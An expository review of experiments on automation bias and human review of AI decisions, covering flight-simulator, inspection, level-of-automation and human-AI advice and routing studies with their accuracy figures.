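Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, tested whether people miss more events when they expect a machine to warn them. In her study for NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, 80 students flew a simple flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, watched four gauges and pressed a button whenever they passed a marked point on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. Skitka told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map never were.

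Each student faced 100 events. The aid gave correct instructions on 88, stayed silent on six and gave wrong instructions on six. The table shows the average number of events students handled correctly, next to the score of an aid acting on its own messages. The unaided students received no instructions that could mislead them, so their overall score counts all six events with wrong instructions as handled correctly.

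| Events | Students alone | Aid alone | Students with aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid correct (88) | 71.9 | 88 | 83.0 |
| Aid silent (6) | 5.8 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Aid wrong (6) | 6.0 | 0 | 2.1 |
| All 100 | 83.7 | 88 | 88.7 |

When the aid was silent, students who had it missed 41% of the events, while unaided students missed 3%. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, they followed it about two thirds of the time, even though a reliable gauge or map on the same screen contradicted it. Yet they scored five points higher overall than the unaided students and slightly higher than the aid alone.

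Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) stress in the abstract of *Does automation bias decision-making?* that people without the automated aid outperformed those with it. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the result as a warning about modern cockpits. Both are right about the events on which the aid failed, where students with the aid did worse than unaided students but better than the aid alone, which got none right. Neither the results on those events nor the overall results support the stronger claim that students with the aid did worse than both unaided students and the aid alone.

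Whether the aid helped overall depends on how much harm each kind of error does. With the aid, the students gave 11.2 more correct responses on the ordinary events and 6.2 fewer on the 12 failures. If a mistake on a failure did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the students would have been safer without the aid. The ratio is approximate because Skitka counted any response to the six silent events as noticing, even a wrong one.

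The aid announced 94% of events, but on average the students thought it announced about 81%. Unlike the workers in Qi and Wang's model, they underrated the machine, yet they still relied on it to detect events. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task made more errors of both kinds.

In another experiment by Skitka, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, with both members responsible for watching the instruments. Pairs and individuals did not differ significantly in how many silent failures they missed or how many wrong instructions they followed. This result is relevant to the AI Act's rule that two people must confirm a biometric match, but the Act requires each of them to check separately. Skitka's pairs shared a screen, and the second member also had a stack of multiplication problems to solve.

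### Inspecting after a robot

In Skitka's experiment, the aid and the student monitored the same instruments at the same time. In many review pipelines, a person instead looks at cases that a machine has already checked. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tested this arrangement with 42 students who searched images of circuit boards for scratches, cracked parts and soldering faults. Half of them worked alone. The others believed that a robot arm in the same room had inspected the boards first, and they saw red marks around the defects it had supposedly found. The robot's inspection was simulated, and the researchers placed the marks themselves.

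The 320 boards had 96 defects, and the robot appeared to find 91 of them. It missed none in the first three quarters of the session and five in the last quarter. Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of these five, and students working after the robot found 3.3. The difference is statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which checks for a drop but not a rise, so the result needs a larger replication.

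The images were blurred except in a small square that followed the mouse, so the software recorded exactly where students looked. Both groups uncovered around 90% of each board, took about the same time and said that they had tried hard. Cymek and colleagues had expected students with the robot to search less of each board and spend less time on it because of social loafing, which means putting in less effort when a partner shares the task. They suggest that these students looked without taking in what they saw. If so, a firm can't tell whether its reviewers are paying attention by logging how long they spend on each case.

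The pairs did well despite the students' lower attention. If the students left the robot's correct marks alone, each pair found about 94 of the 96 defects, or 98%, compared with 95% for the robot alone and about 80% for the students alone. Because of the lower attention, each pair missed only about one more defect, as one would expect under the either-can-block rule. However, the robot made no false marks, so we can't tell from this experiment whether people would have removed any.

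If people relaxed just as much with a weaker robot, the two together would catch fewer defects than an unaided person once the robot's catch rate fell below about 55%, based on how the two groups did on the five missed defects. But people don't seem to relax as much behind a poor inspector. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* cites earlier studies that found no loafing behind a moderately reliable human partner, and others in which people worked harder to make up for a bad one.

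### Ten levels of automation on one task

Some experiments compare people who have a machine's help with people who don't. Others vary the amount of automation on a single task.

In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied people doing a navigation task with an expert system that gave varying amounts of help. When the system failed, people who had relied on it took longer to decide what to do. They had also lost some situation awareness, meaning their grasp of what was happening, what it meant and what would happen next. Intermediate levels of automation preserved more of this awareness than full automation did. The experiment therefore became an argument for intermediate automation, because people who still took part in decisions were better placed to take over.

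Endsley and David Kaber then compared ten levels of automation. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes the set-up. Thirty students watched coloured boxes of different sizes drift towards the centre of a screen. They earned points for clearing boxes and lost points for any that reached it. There were too many boxes to clear them all, so the students needed a strategy. In some trials the automation cut out three times, for a minute each time, and the student had to continue by hand. In others the screen froze while the student answered questions about the state of the task.

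The levels differ in who draws up options, who chooses among them and who carries out the choice. The last column shows where a level stood out.

| Level | Draws up options | Chooses | Carries out | How it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Most boxes missed |
| 2. Action support | Person | Person | Both | Many boxes cleared |
| 3. Batch processing | Person | Person | Computer | Many boxes cleared; poor recovery from failure |
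| 4. Shared control | Both | Person | Both | Fewer cleared than at 2 and 3 |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Person | Computer | Fewer cleared than at 2 and 3 |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Fewer cleared than at 2 and 3; better understanding |
| 7. Rigid system | Computer | Person | Computer | Among the fewest missed |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Computer | Computer | Fewer cleared than at 2 and 3; among the fewest missed; poor recovery; better understanding |
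| 9. Supervisory control | Computer | Computer | Computer | Better understanding |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Better understanding |

At level 9 the person still helps to monitor the task, while at level 10 the computer does that too.

Students cleared fewer boxes at levels 4, 5, 6 and 8, and at all four the person and the computer drew up options together. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) reports that this joint approach did significantly worse than having either the person or the computer generate options alone. A mixture can therefore do worse than both of its parts, though this result covers one function within a larger task. A plausible reason is that students spent time reading the computer's suggestions as well as thinking of their own.

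No level was worst on every measure. At level 8, students did badly on boxes cleared and on recovery from failure, but it was one of the two best levels for keeping boxes from slipping through. At level 3, students did well while the automation worked but badly when it stopped, because they had queued up future moves and weren't looking at the current state of the screen. The experiment had only 30 students, so it may have missed smaller differences.

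In review, a person who approves or rejects a flagged command is mostly choosing, which is not the function that produced the dip. When the person and the computer shared the choice, performance did not differ significantly from when either chose alone. The dip is more relevant to a reviewer who has to work out a fix while an AI also proposes fixes.

The ten levels differed in the computer's role but not in the share of time it was in charge. Kaber's dissertation, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, also varied that share, running automation for 0, 20, 40, 60 or 100% of the time. The share of time had little effect on performance compared with the level of automation.

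An experiment with pilots found something closer to a peak in monitoring performance under partial automation. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, Hancock (2013) had 12 pilots steer a simulated aircraft, watch a set of lights and gauges, and fire at targets on the ground. Only the targeting was automated. Under partial automation the computer found and identified the target and the pilot fired, while under full automation the computer fired too. Pilots responded to the lights and gauges faster under partial automation than under full automation, even though they had slightly more to do. However, Hancock told them that after the fully automated trial they would have to report how many targets the computer had destroyed correctly, and keeping that count may have slowed their responses.

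### A slope in each direction

Single experiments like these point in different directions, and most are small. The 2014 meta-analysis that supported the lumberjack hypothesis combined 18 of them. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020), written by three of the meta-analysis's four authors, summarises its results. At higher degrees of automation, people and machines together did better in routine conditions and people reported less workload, but performance was worse when the automation failed, and situation awareness was lower.

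The meta-analysis ranked the conditions within each experiment from least to most automated and used Kendall's tau to measure whether performance followed the same order. Tau is +1 if performance improves at every step, −1 if it worsens at every step and zero if there is no overall trend. It averaged +0.51 for routine performance (16 experiments) and −0.34 for performance by hand after a breakdown (nine experiments). Of those nine, five showed a decline, three essentially no trend and one an improvement.

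Neither trend reverses at medium automation. If routine performance had dipped there and then recovered, its average tau would have been closer to zero. But the method can't rule out dips in particular experiments. If performance is worst at the middle of three levels and equal at the two ends, tau is exactly zero, just as it would be if automation had no effect. Endsley and Kaber's ten-level experiment had a tau of only 0.025 for performance after a breakdown, although participants clearly recovered worse at some levels than at others.

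More automation improves performance on routine cases but worsens it when the machine fails, so overall safety is an average of the two, weighted by how often the machine fails. Suppose low automation handles 90% of routine cases and 80% of machine failures correctly, medium automation 95% and 60%, and high automation 99% and 20%.

| Machine fails on | Low automation | Medium automation | High automation |
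|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of cases | 89.9% | 94.7% | 98.2% |
| 10% of cases | 89.0% | 91.5% | 91.1% |
| 20% of cases | 88.0% | 88.0% | 83.2% |

High automation is best when failures are rare, and medium automation is slightly ahead when the machine fails on 10% of cases. Medium automation is never the worst here, but it could be if most of the harm came from moving from low to medium automation and most of the benefit came from moving from medium to high. For example, suppose low, medium and high automation scored 90%, 91% and 99% on routine cases and 80%, 30% and 20% when the machine failed. With failures on 10% of cases, the overall scores would be 89.0%, 84.9% and 91.1%.

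In the meta-analysis, the harm began when the machine went from analysing information to recommending or choosing actions. In experiments that crossed this line, the average tau for performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but only two experiments contributed to that figure. If the pattern holds, losing a monitor that highlights a suspicious file path is safer than losing one that recommends a verdict.

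The slope also can't be extended to a system with no human in it. Performance after a breakdown means how well a person takes over, so every experiment that measured it had a person present, even at full automation. Endsley and Kaber's students sat in front of the screen at level 10 and resumed control when the computer stopped. Removing them would have eliminated both the harm from their mistakes and the benefit of their rescues. The experiments measured neither, so the finding that people take over badly from a highly automated system is not evidence that the system would be safer without them.

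"Failure" also has a narrower meaning in these takeover tests than in review. The automation stops and the person has to do the job by hand, much as they would if a content filter went offline. A filter that keeps running but misses a bad post is more like Skitka's silent aid. The meta-analysis counted errors of that kind under situation awareness, where the average tau was −0.29 and individual results were mixed.

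### The dispute over realistic control rooms

Most of these participants were students who had just learned the task. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, object that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone else, and that one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. As automation increased, routine performance improved in one of the four, declined in another and showed no trend in the other two. Only one of the four measured performance after a breakdown, and it found no effect. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the hypothesis may hold for simple tasks but see little support for it in complex work.

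*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* reports or reanalyses experiments in realistic nuclear control-room simulators. In one, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on situation awareness, workload or performance under failure. Most participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, and they worked alone instead of in crews. A second experiment used licensed operators and four degrees of procedure automation. As automation increased, the operators' performance did not change and their situation awareness improved, but they reported more difficulty staying involved, as the lumberjack hypothesis predicts.

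A third study tried to rank six realistic scenarios by level of automation. The researchers measured how often and for how long each automatic device was active and how much the operators did by hand. Almost any ranking was possible, depending on the formula. This is a serious problem for the claim that oversight is weakest at intermediate levels of automation, because there may be no agreed way to identify those levels in a real plant or review pipeline.

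Jamieson and Skraaning published the operator experiment in 2019 and concluded that the lumberjack model has little to offer designers of complex systems. Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested the model. The automation helped operators through a procedure on the plant's pressure relief system, and it kept working. The failure was a valve that didn't close. One would expect a working aid to help people deal with a broken valve, and more automation might well help more.

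The reply also questions whether asking operators which plant readings were important at that moment measures situation awareness, because an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The experiment also did not measure routine performance, and with eight crews in each ordering of the conditions, it may have been too small to detect a real decline.

The objection about the valve seems to rule out that experiment as a test of the model. Evidence from complex work is still missing, though, and Wickens and colleagues say the question remains open. The two sides disagree about whether performance under failure declines as automation increases or stays about the same. Neither side reports a low point at intermediate levels of automation in the control-room experiments.

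## Experiments in which AI advises and a person decides

Control-room experiments show how people cope with different levels of automation, but rarely how well the machine would have done alone. Many experiments on AI advice do show this, because they measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

Vaccaro and colleagues searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 and found 74 papers that reported all three scores. The papers covered 106 experiments and yielded 370 comparisons, since many experiments tested several designs. In more than 95% of the human-AI combinations, a person made the final decision.

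### The average combination

To pool results measured on different scales, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each one to Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two average scores as a multiple of the spread in individual scores:

*g* = *J* × (average of the combination − average of the comparison) / pooled standard deviation

The factor *J* is slightly below 1 (about 0.98 for two groups of 20) and is needed because small samples tend to give differences that are too large. By convention, a *g* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If individual accuracy has a standard deviation of ten percentage points, a *g* of −0.23 means a loss of about 2.3 points.

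| Combination compared with | All 370 comparisons (95% interval) | AI stronger alone (249) | People stronger alone (121) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better part | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.54 | +0.46 |
| People alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.74 | +0.40 |
| AI alone | +0.30 (−0.03 to 0.62) | −0.53 | +2.20 |
| Worse part | +1.14 (0.90 to 1.38) | +0.76 | +2.05 |

Some figures that should match differ slightly because they come from separate statistical models.

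The loss of 0.23 supports the claim that mixed arrangements do worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever is better. But *g* against the worse of the two is large and positive, so mixed arrangements don't typically do worse than both. They beat the worse one on average in every subgroup that Vaccaro and colleagues examined, by at least 0.72.

Individual results varied widely around these averages. Among the 315 comparisons that measured accuracy on decision tasks, people and AI together did better than either alone in 140 (44%). The gap between the combination and whichever did worse alone had a standard deviation of about 1.4, so some designs may well have done worse than both.

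Comparing the combination with the better of people alone and the AI alone is slightly unfair to the combination, because the better one is picked after the results are in. A firm has to choose between people and the AI beforehand, and chance will often make the winner of any one experiment look better than it is. The gain over people alone, however, may be overstated, because smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when researchers or journals are more likely to publish positive results.

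### When the AI is better than its reviewer

Most review is what Vaccaro and colleagues call a decision task, in which people choose between set options or give a number. On these tasks, people and AI together scored 0.27 lower than the better of the two alone. On creation tasks they scored 0.19 higher, but this rests on only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024) gives diagnosing patients and spotting deepfakes as examples of decisions, and summarising social media posts as an example of creation. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work needs some human insight but also involves a lot of routine filling-in, which AI does well.

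Whether people or the AI were better at the task alone mattered more. The combination usually did better than either alone when people were better, but when the AI was better, adding a person usually made the result worse than the AI's alone.

The hotel-review and bird experiments show how this can happen. Without advice, people were less accurate than the AI on the reviews (55% versus 73%) and more accurate on the birds (81% versus 73%). To work out how people used the advice, suppose that each task has two possible answers, that people and the AI make independent errors, and that people keep their answer whenever the AI agrees with it.

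| Out of 100 cases | Hotel reviews | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Person and AI both right | 40 | 59 |
| Only the AI right | 33 | 14 |
| Only the person right | 15 | 22 |
| Both wrong | 12 | 5 |
| Right with advice | 69 | 90 |
| Share of disagreements settled correctly | 60% | 86% |
| Share settled correctly by always siding with the stronger part | 69% | 61% |

When people disagreed with the AI about the reviews, they chose the right answer more often than they would have by chance, but they would have done even better by always accepting the AI's answer. With the birds, they were good at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at judging advice about it. This would explain the difference, although none of the pooled experiments was designed to test it.

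### How people settle disagreements

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examined how people responded when an AI disagreed with them, using ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions on skin cancer, colonoscopies, deepfakes, fake reviews and similar tasks. The AI disagreed with the person's own judgement in about a third of cases and was usually right when it did. People switched to a correct AI answer only 34% of the time. When the AI was wrong, they kept their own correct answer 80% of the time.

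At these rates, people settled about 52% of disagreements correctly, while siding with the AI every time would have settled 62% correctly. People in these datasets therefore lost more accuracy by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice, so automation bias was not the main problem.

Berger and colleagues propose that, instead of the AI advising a person, the two judge each case separately. If they agree, their verdict stands, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's verdict breaks the tie. This was more accurate than advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points on average. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

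The tiebreakers sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right, but rejected its answer only 47% of the time when it was wrong. By the same arithmetic, they settled 62% of disagreements correctly, no better than if they had always sided with the AI. Tiebreaking did better than advice because it led to more agreement with the AI, which was right in 77% of cases overall.

The alternative was about 12 points less accurate than advised people on the cases the AI got wrong, and 17 points less accurate than unaided people. Advice is the better choice if a mistake on those cases does more than about three times as much harm as a mistake on the others. Berger and colleagues calculated the alternative's results by combining judgements that people had already made alone, so nobody worked under the arrangement itself. A real tiebreaker would probably know that the case was in dispute.

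### Few chances to learn

People may use advice badly because they never find out when it is wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled and found that participants were told the right answer after their decisions in only ten. Compared with the better of the person or the AI working alone, the effect size for the two together was *g* = +0.12 with this feedback and −0.17 without it.

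The evidence for that difference is weak. The 95% interval runs from −0.01 to 0.69, and the Bayes factor is 2.36, so the data are only about 2.4 times as likely if feedback matters as if it doesn't.

The evidence that feedback helps was stronger when the AI also explained its verdicts (Bayes factor 21). With explanations but no feedback, people and AI together scored 0.31 below the better of the two alone, but with both they scored 0.30 above it. Explanations may make any verdict sound convincing until people see how often such verdicts are wrong. However, only 24 comparisons had both explanations and feedback, and the interval for their gain includes zero. No study randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies that gave it may have differed in other ways.

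Feedback would also be hard to provide in much real review, where the correct answer becomes known months later or never. When bad cases are rare, feedback could even lead reviewers to miss more of them, because it can cause the low-prevalence effect.

The reanalysis also shows that the pooled experiments were little like ordinary work. Participants judged a median of 30 cases, and about nine in ten comparisons came from studies with a single session. All the experiments took place in a laboratory or online, and participants did one task at a time. At work, a developer may have to approve an agent's commands while trying to finish a program, and a content moderator may be reviewing posts in the sixth hour of a shift.

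Thirty cases are also too few to study rare failures. If an AI errs once in 1,000 cases, 97% of participants who see 30 cases will not see an error. Researchers avoid this problem by using an AI that errs often, but the frequent errors remind participants to stay alert.

Average accuracy can also hide the benefit of a reviewer who catches rare errors. Suppose an AI is right 99.9% of the time, and a reviewer corrects half of its errors but wrongly overturns 0.2% of its correct verdicts. Accuracy falls to about 99.75%, so the AI and reviewer together do worse than the AI alone. The reviewer is still worth having if each of the AI's errors does more than four times as much harm as a wrongly overturned verdict. Vaccaro and colleagues make the same point about radiology and bail decisions, where a rare error can be extremely harmful.

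### Recruiters with good and bad advice

Dell'Acqua tested how professionals respond to the quality of the advice in a task close to their normal job. He hired 181 recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide which candidates to interview, based only on mathematical ability. The applications used data from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so each one had a right answer. The recruiters charged $40 an hour on average and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

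Dell'Acqua randomly assigned each recruiter to one of four groups. One group had no AI, and the others had an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% or practically always. The recruiters knew how accurate their AI was. They practiced on 12 applications with feedback, eight of them with the AI's help, so they had more chance to learn than participants in most of the pooled experiments. The results cover the remaining 32 applications and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

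| Group | Recruiters' accuracy | Compared with the AI alone | Followed the AI | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.3% | – | – | 20.2 |
| 75% accurate AI | 75.4% | About equal | 53% | 30.2 |
| 85% accurate AI | 74.4% | 11 points lower | 74% | 18.8 |
| Perfect AI | 84.8% | 15 points lower | 85% | 18.8 |

All three groups with an AI scored higher than the unaided recruiters, so none did worse than both the unaided recruiters and the AI alone. The gain with the 85% accurate AI was small enough to be due to chance. Recruiters with the 85% accurate AI or the perfect one would have scored much higher by accepting every recommendation.

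Recruiters with the 85% accurate AI spent about 11 seconds less on each application than those with the 75% accurate AI, which fits the title of Dell'Acqua's paper, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. The difference is far too large to put down to chance. But inattention can't explain why recruiters did worse than the 85% accurate AI, since accepting every recommendation would have made them right 85% of the time. Those given the 85% accurate AI rejected about a quarter of its recommendations, and the table's figures imply that about 70% of those rejections were mistakes, whereas the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's theorem are never wrong when they investigate. Even recruiters who knew that their AI was almost always right overruled it on 15% of applications.

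The paper's best-known finding is that recruiters did better with the worse of the two imperfect AIs. Their share of correct decisions was one percentage point higher with that AI, and a gap at least that large would appear about half the time if the two AIs were equally helpful (*p* = 0.52). The gap was clearer on a ten-point scale that also reflected recruiters' confidence (*p* = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the statistical controls). The evidence is good that weaker AI made people look harder, but thin that it led to better decisions.

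The 53% in the table is hard to reconcile with the other figures. For recruiters to be right 75% of the time while disagreeing as often as the 53% implies with an AI that is also right 75% of the time, they would have had to correct about 95% of its errors. That is implausible for people who are right 72% of the time alone. The AI may have been less accurate on the 32 scored applications than overall, or the statistical adjustments may have shifted the estimates. The safer conclusion is only that recruiters followed better AIs more often.

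Recruiters who reported considerable experience gained more than other recruiters from the 75% accurate AI (3.1 points compared with 0.4), but less from the perfect one (10.9 compared with 16.8). Dell'Acqua's explanation is that experienced recruiters are more willing to depart from the AI's advice, which helps when the advice is poor and hurts when it is excellent.

### Newer AI systems

The pooled experiments stop in mid-2023, before most of today's AI systems existed. By then, people and AI working together seemed to be losing less compared with whichever of the two did better alone. The loss was 0.56 in studies from 2020 and 0.47 in those from 2021, and the 2022 and 2023 studies showed no loss on average.

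That improvement has not carried over to generative AI. *AutoAnalysis*, the 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues, covers only generative AI and shares almost no experiments with the original. Combinations of people and AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, slightly less than in the original. Where researchers had also tested the AI alone, combinations scored 0.35 below whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (95% interval −0.52 to −0.18), or 0.20 below when outlying experiments were excluded. Results were better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task.

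For *AutoAnalysis*, AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the numbers. A model from a different company rechecked the figures from 30 papers and found no mistakes in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that their checks were small and that different models can still make similar errors.

Medical studies show a similar pattern. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues of 52 health-care studies. AI generally helped clinicians, but clinicians using AI outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* describes a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to a language model did not improve doctors' diagnoses, although the model alone outperformed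 the doctors. It also mentions a study by McDuff and colleagues in which a language model did make doctors more accurate.

Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, found better results when people could talk to the AI. They analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two chat models. People alone were right 55.5% of the time, GPT-4o 71% and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B 39%. Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by about 24 percentage points and Llama raised it by about 16, so with either model, people did better than they or the model did alone. People improved even on questions that the model couldn't answer alone. Part of that gain might come from rephrasing the question, which gives the model another attempt.

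Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same method to older experiments in which 1,621 people saw the AI's answer and an explanation but couldn't reply. On average, these pairs also did better than either the person or the AI alone, but nearly all of the gain came from people accepting correct answers. On every question the AI got wrong, people with advice did worse than people without it, though still better than the AI alone, which got none of those questions right. Skitka's students showed the same pattern when their aid failed. A reviewer who sees only a flag and a short reason is more like the participants who couldn't reply to the AI than those who could question it.

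Both chat models date from 2024, and newer ones are far more capable. If the pattern in the 2024 meta-analysis holds, AI will outperform its reviewer on more tasks as it improves, so giving a person the final say would lower average accuracy more often than it does now, even while the AI's advice makes that person more accurate.

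## Experiments in which AI takes some cases and people take the rest

Even when an AI is more accurate than its reviewers on average, it is usually less accurate than they are on some cases. Routing is meant to send those cases to people and the rest to the AI. Experiments on routing come closest to showing how accuracy changes with the share of cases automated, because researchers can vary that share while keeping the task, the people and the AI the same.

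### Routing by confidence

In the usual method, the AI judges every case and gives each verdict a confidence score. If the score is above a threshold the designer has picked, the AI's verdict stands. People decide the other cases, so raising the threshold moves cases from the AI to people. Computer scientists call this selective prediction or learning to defer, and some breast screening programmes sort mammograms in a similar way.

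A confidence score is calibrated if the AI is right on about 90% of the cases it scores at 0.9, about 70% of those it scores at 0.7, and so on. Routing can work with a badly calibrated score, as long as the AI is less accurate on low-scoring cases than on high-scoring ones. People's accuracy must also fall less than the AI's on the low-scoring cases, because sending those cases to people doesn't improve accuracy if both find them equally hard.

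Let *q* be the share of cases that go to people, and let *C*, *H* and *M* again be the accuracy of the mixed arrangement, of people alone and of the AI alone. Then:

*C* − *M* = *q* × (people's accuracy minus the AI's, on the cases people receive)

*C* − *H* = (1 − *q*) × (the AI's accuracy minus people's, on the cases the AI keeps)

Routing therefore beats the AI alone if people are better on the cases they receive, and it beats people alone if the AI is better on the cases it keeps. It does worse than both only if people and the AI each get the cases the other would judge better. If a designer routed cases at random, accuracy would change linearly from *M* to *H* as *q* rose, with no dip. This assumes that routing doesn't change how well people judge a given case.

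### Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiment

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested routing at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from answers Google's chatbot had given to users. The task was to decide whether each sentence was accurate. Three trained fact-checkers had judged every sentence, and their majority verdict counted as the right answer.

The AI was a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro that split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded runs with formatting faults, which left about 33 on average. They used the most common verdict as the AI's answer and the share of runs that produced it as the confidence score. For example, a verdict reached in 30 of 33 runs would have a confidence score of 0.91.

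The people were 475 online workers with no special training in fact-checking. A single worker was right 75.1% of the time. Each sentence received about five or six verdicts, and the majority verdict was right 80.6% of the time. The AI alone was right 87.7% of the time.

At a threshold of 0.62, the AI decided 1,638 sentences and left 280 to people. The figures for the sentences the AI decided can be calculated from the other figures.

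| Sentences | Number | AI right | Majority of people right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence above 0.62 | 1,638 | 92.4% | 82.2% |
| Confidence 0.62 or below | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

Combining the AI's verdicts on the 1,638 sentences with people's verdicts on the 280 gives an accuracy of 89.3%, compared with 80.6% for people alone and 87.7% for the AI alone. Accuracy is therefore higher with 85% of the review automated than with none or all of it automated. Dividing the sentences this way could be more accurate than using the AI alone at thresholds up to about 0.74, which would send a little under a third of the sentences to people.

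The gain over the AI alone is small, about 31 sentences, and part of it comes from polling several people. In a later round, individual workers without help were right on 67.3% of the 280 hard sentences. With one such worker per sentence, routing would have reached about 88.7% accuracy.

On the same numbers, routing would have done worse than both people alone and the AI alone if the scores had been reversed, so that the AI kept the 280 sentences it found hardest and people decided the other 1,638. Accuracy would then have been 79.0%. With the scores as they were, routing would have done worse than people alone only if people had got fewer than 33 of their 280 sentences right.

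### Where the remaining errors are

After routing, about 205 sentences still had the wrong verdict. People made about 80 of these errors on the 280 sentences escalated to them, a rate of 29%. The AI made about 125 on the 1,638 sentences it kept, a rate of just under 8%. Yet about three in five of all the errors were in sentences that no person would have seen.

The error rate after escalation was high, but people received those sentences because they were hard, and the AI would have got about 111 of them wrong. The rate alone therefore doesn't show that human review was the weak point. Even flawless reviewers would have left the AI's 125 confident mistakes in place, which limits accuracy at this threshold to about 93.5%. A higher threshold would show people more of those mistakes, but also more correct verdicts that they might overturn.

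### Helping people with the hard cases

Jain and colleagues also tried to improve people's accuracy on the sentences they received. They divided workers into ten groups, one with no help and nine that saw different parts of the AI's output. The table shows how accurate individual workers in three of the groups were on the 280 sentences. The 45% is calculated from the other figures.

| What workers saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All 280 |
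|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Workers who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts followed them whether they were right or wrong, so the help did almost as much harm as good. Workers over-relied on the AI in the same way when they also saw a confidence score, and when they saw only the overall verdict and its confidence score. A wrong verdict shown alone also lowered accuracy, but the drop was small enough that it could be due to chance.

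Workers showed no sign of over-reliance when given search results alone, search results with quotations, or a "debate" in which the AI argued for both answers. Of these, only the quotations helped when the AI was right. The workers may have ignored the debate, which was twice as long as any other kind of help.

Quotations were also the only help that clearly raised accuracy overall (*p* = 0.023), but with nine kinds of help tested, one result of that strength is weak evidence. A follow-up experiment collected more verdicts from workers who saw quotations. Their majority verdict was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised the accuracy of routing to 91.3%. People's mistakes fell to about 43, so roughly three quarters of the remaining errors were in sentences left to the AI.

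However, the follow-up was open to people who had taken part before, and practice may explain much of the improvement. In a third wave, individual workers without help were right on 74.1% of the hard sentences, up from 67.3%. Routing to these practised workers was 90.3% accurate without help and 90.5% accurate with quotations, a negligible difference. Showing them everything, including reasoning, verdicts and confidence, lowered their individual accuracy to 70.0% and the accuracy of routing to 88.9%. That was still better than the AI alone, but worse than routing to workers who were shown nothing.

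Jain and colleagues offered some workers a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their verdicts right. The bonus did not significantly raise overall accuracy, and workers who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still relied on them too much.

### Predicting how a design will perform

There are too many ways to divide cases and present advice to test them all. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025, updated August 2026) found a shortcut and tested it on another fact-checking task. OpenAI's GPT-4o, without web access, gave each statement a calibrated probability *x* of being true. The researchers then measured *V*(*x*), the chance that a person who sees *x* classifies the statement correctly.

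An AI deciding alone calls a statement true when *x* is above 0.5 and false when it is below, so its chance of being right is whichever is larger of *x* and 1 − *x*. The best choice for each statement follows from comparing this with *V*(*x*):

- At *x* = 0.5, the AI is right half the time and people are right 62% of the time, so a person should decide.
- At *x* = 0.24, the AI is right 76% of the time and people who see that figure are right about 73% of the time, so the AI should decide.

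The two are equally accurate at about 0.33 and 0.69. The best policy sends people the statements between these values and automates the rest.

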